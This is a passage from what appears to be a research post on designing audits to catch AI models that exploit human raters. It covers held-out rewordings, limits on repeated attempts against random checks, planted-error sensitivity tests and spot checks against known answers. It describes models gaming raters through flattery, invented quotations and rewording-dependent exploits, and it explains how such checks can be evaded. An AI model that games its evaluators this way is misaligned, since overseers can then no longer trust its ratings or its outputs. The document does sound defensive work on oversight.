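| Held-out audit | Wording-dependent exploits that training has had no reason to hide | Errors that are the same in every version |
| Types of rewording never used in training | Exploits that survive only the familiar types | Errors that survive the new types too |
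| Stored results and a limit on attempts | Repeated tries that might succeed by luck | Exploits that pass every time |
| Sensitivity test | Raters who overlook planted faults | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |
| Spot check against known answers | Any error in the checked items, including constant ones | Errors on questions with no trusted answer |

### Audits and rewordings kept out of training

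A held-out audit never influences training or model selection. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* states that what developers don't train on determines their ability to measure alignment.

Developers can apply the same idea to parts of an audit, for example by using paraphrases in training and reserving translation, layout changes and free rewriting by people for testing. If 5% of responses fail on paraphrases and 20% fail on the reserved types, the model has probably adapted to the paraphrases. If 5% fail on both, either there are few exploits or the exploits survive both kinds of change. Each reserved type will gradually become less informative if developers keep adjusting the model in response to its results, so they need to add new types over time.

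A held-out test also has to be strong. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an unfavourable case in which only 1% of training methods produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the test as misaligned ones. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The post suggests that several decent, independent tests could replace one very good test. Five independent tests of this strength would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the chance to about 24%. Five invariance audits would add much less, because a model that relies on invariant exploits would probably pass them all.

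A comment on the post points out that training methods may succeed or fail together. In the post's main example, a test passes 10% of misaligned models. If every available method produces a misaligned model, a developer who tries ten of them still has a 65% chance of getting at least one model that passes.

### Repeated attempts against a random check

The same arithmetic applies to a single response submitted repeatedly. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a random check catches an exploit with probability c on each independent attempt, the exploit gets through at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − cᴺ. With c = 0.9 and ten attempts, this probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

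| Caught on each attempt | Passes at least once in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Resubmitting the same input doesn't help an attacker if the check always gives that input the same result. Lucas and colleagues compared randomised smoothing with a version that reused the same noise for every prediction. The random version was less robust against an attacker who kept trying, even when each prediction combined 100 noisy copies.

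Lucas and colleagues also tested whether fixing the noise made a defence easier to attack in the usual way. With the diffusion purifier DiffPure, accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% when the noise was fixed to one pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns did as well as full randomness. Fixing the noise made little or no difference to two other defences. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible.

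That advice needs some care in an audit. Training on average reward already discourages an exploit that usually fails, which is why the audit nearly eliminated framing-dependent exploits in the earlier invented example. Repeated attempts do the most damage when only the best result counts, such as when a developer picks one response out of many or reruns an audit after a disappointing result. Reusing a few fixed rewordings throughout training would also encourage exploits that work only on those rewordings.

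An auditor can avoid both problems by drawing new rewordings for each new response and storing the verdict, so that resubmitting the same response returns the stored verdict. The auditor has to store the verdict as well as the rewordings because a different group of raters may judge the same words differently. A slightly edited response would still count as new, so the auditor also needs to limit and record the number of attempts. To keep the chance that an exploit passes at least once in ten attempts below 5%, the audit would have to catch it about 99.5% of the time.

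### Planted errors

A sensitivity test is the reverse of an invariance audit. The auditor changes the real quality of a response and checks whether the rating changes with it. Suppose an answer deserves 7 and gets 7, and the auditor then plants a false claim that lowers its quality to 4. If raters still give it 7, they overrate it by 3 points, and they would probably do the same for every faithful rewording. This test exposes the rater who gives everything 50 out of 100, as well as a rater who judges by length, as long as the planted error leaves the length unchanged.

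It can also show when raters lack the time or knowledge to check a response, which an invariance audit can't do. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used code with deliberately inserted bugs. Contractors of the kind who had helped train ChatGPT wrote critiques of the code. They took a median of 50 minutes per task but caught far fewer of the bugs than model critics did. They had experience with Python but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a task needed. The researchers say this group does not represent the best that people can do. The task also differed from rating, since the contractors had to describe problems instead of giving a score.

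The share of planted errors that raters catch also helps in interpreting other results. *calibrating alignment evals* argues that a 97% pass rate means something very different if a test catches 60% of faults than if it catches 99%. If the test raises no false alarms, a 3% failure rate implies that 5% of responses are faulty in the first case and about 3% in the second.

This calculation assumes that raters catch real faults as often as planted ones, which is doubtful because training favours the faults that raters miss. If raters caught 60% of planted errors but only 10% of those in the trained model's responses, a measured failure rate of 3% would mean that 30% of responses were faulty. Auditors can reduce the problem by planting errors copied from trained models, such as the invented quotations that persuaded evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study. The audit would still miss kinds of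 error that nobody has discovered.

A sensitivity test also misses a constant bonus. If flattery adds 2 points both before and after the auditor plants a fault, the bonus cancels out and the rating still falls by the right amount.

### Spot checks against known answers

To measure a constant bonus, the auditor has to know what the rating should have been. Some questions have verifiable answers, and for others an expert can spend hours on a response that raters judge in minutes. These checks are slow, but an auditor can learn a lot from a small number of them. In the invented training example, the auditor could not use the flag rate to distinguish a model with 14% exploits from one with 53%. Carefully grading 50 randomly chosen responses from each model would reveal about 7 exploits in the first and about 26 in the second.

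*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that combining a few spot checks with rewards for raters who agree with one another can backfire. The paper studies students who grade one another's essays. If all the graders rely on an essay's length and formatting, which they can see at a glance, they will agree without reading carefully. The paper proves that no general scheme based only on graders' reports can guarantee that honest effort earns every grader the highest reward, because such a scheme can't distinguish the intended information from an easily observed signal that all the graders share.

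An invented example shows how rewarding agreement makes spot checks less effective. A grader passes or fails each essay, and careful reading takes effort worth 1 unit of pay. A careful verdict matches a trusted grader's 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a verdict based on length. The grader earns 10 units for each match.

- If the trusted grader checks a share p of the essays and the rest earn a flat rate, careful reading gains 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) × p = 4p. It is worth the effort when p is above 25%.
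- Now suppose that each unchecked essay pays 10 for agreeing with another grader, and that all the other graders judge by length. A careful grader agrees with them only half of the time and so loses 5 on each unchecked essay. Careful reading pays only if 4p − 5(1 − p) is more than 1, so p must be above 67%.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that spot checks, with a flat rate for all other work, give stronger incentives for honest effort and need fewer trusted grades than any suitable scheme they knew of that pays raters for agreeing. Paying raters for passing an invariance audit would also tempt them to rate by length, which hardly changes under most rewordings.

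The checked questions also need to resemble the unchecked ones. If they all come from mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, training could leave a model honest about mathematics while it exploits raters on history or medical advice. Spot checks on mathematics would not reveal the exploitation.
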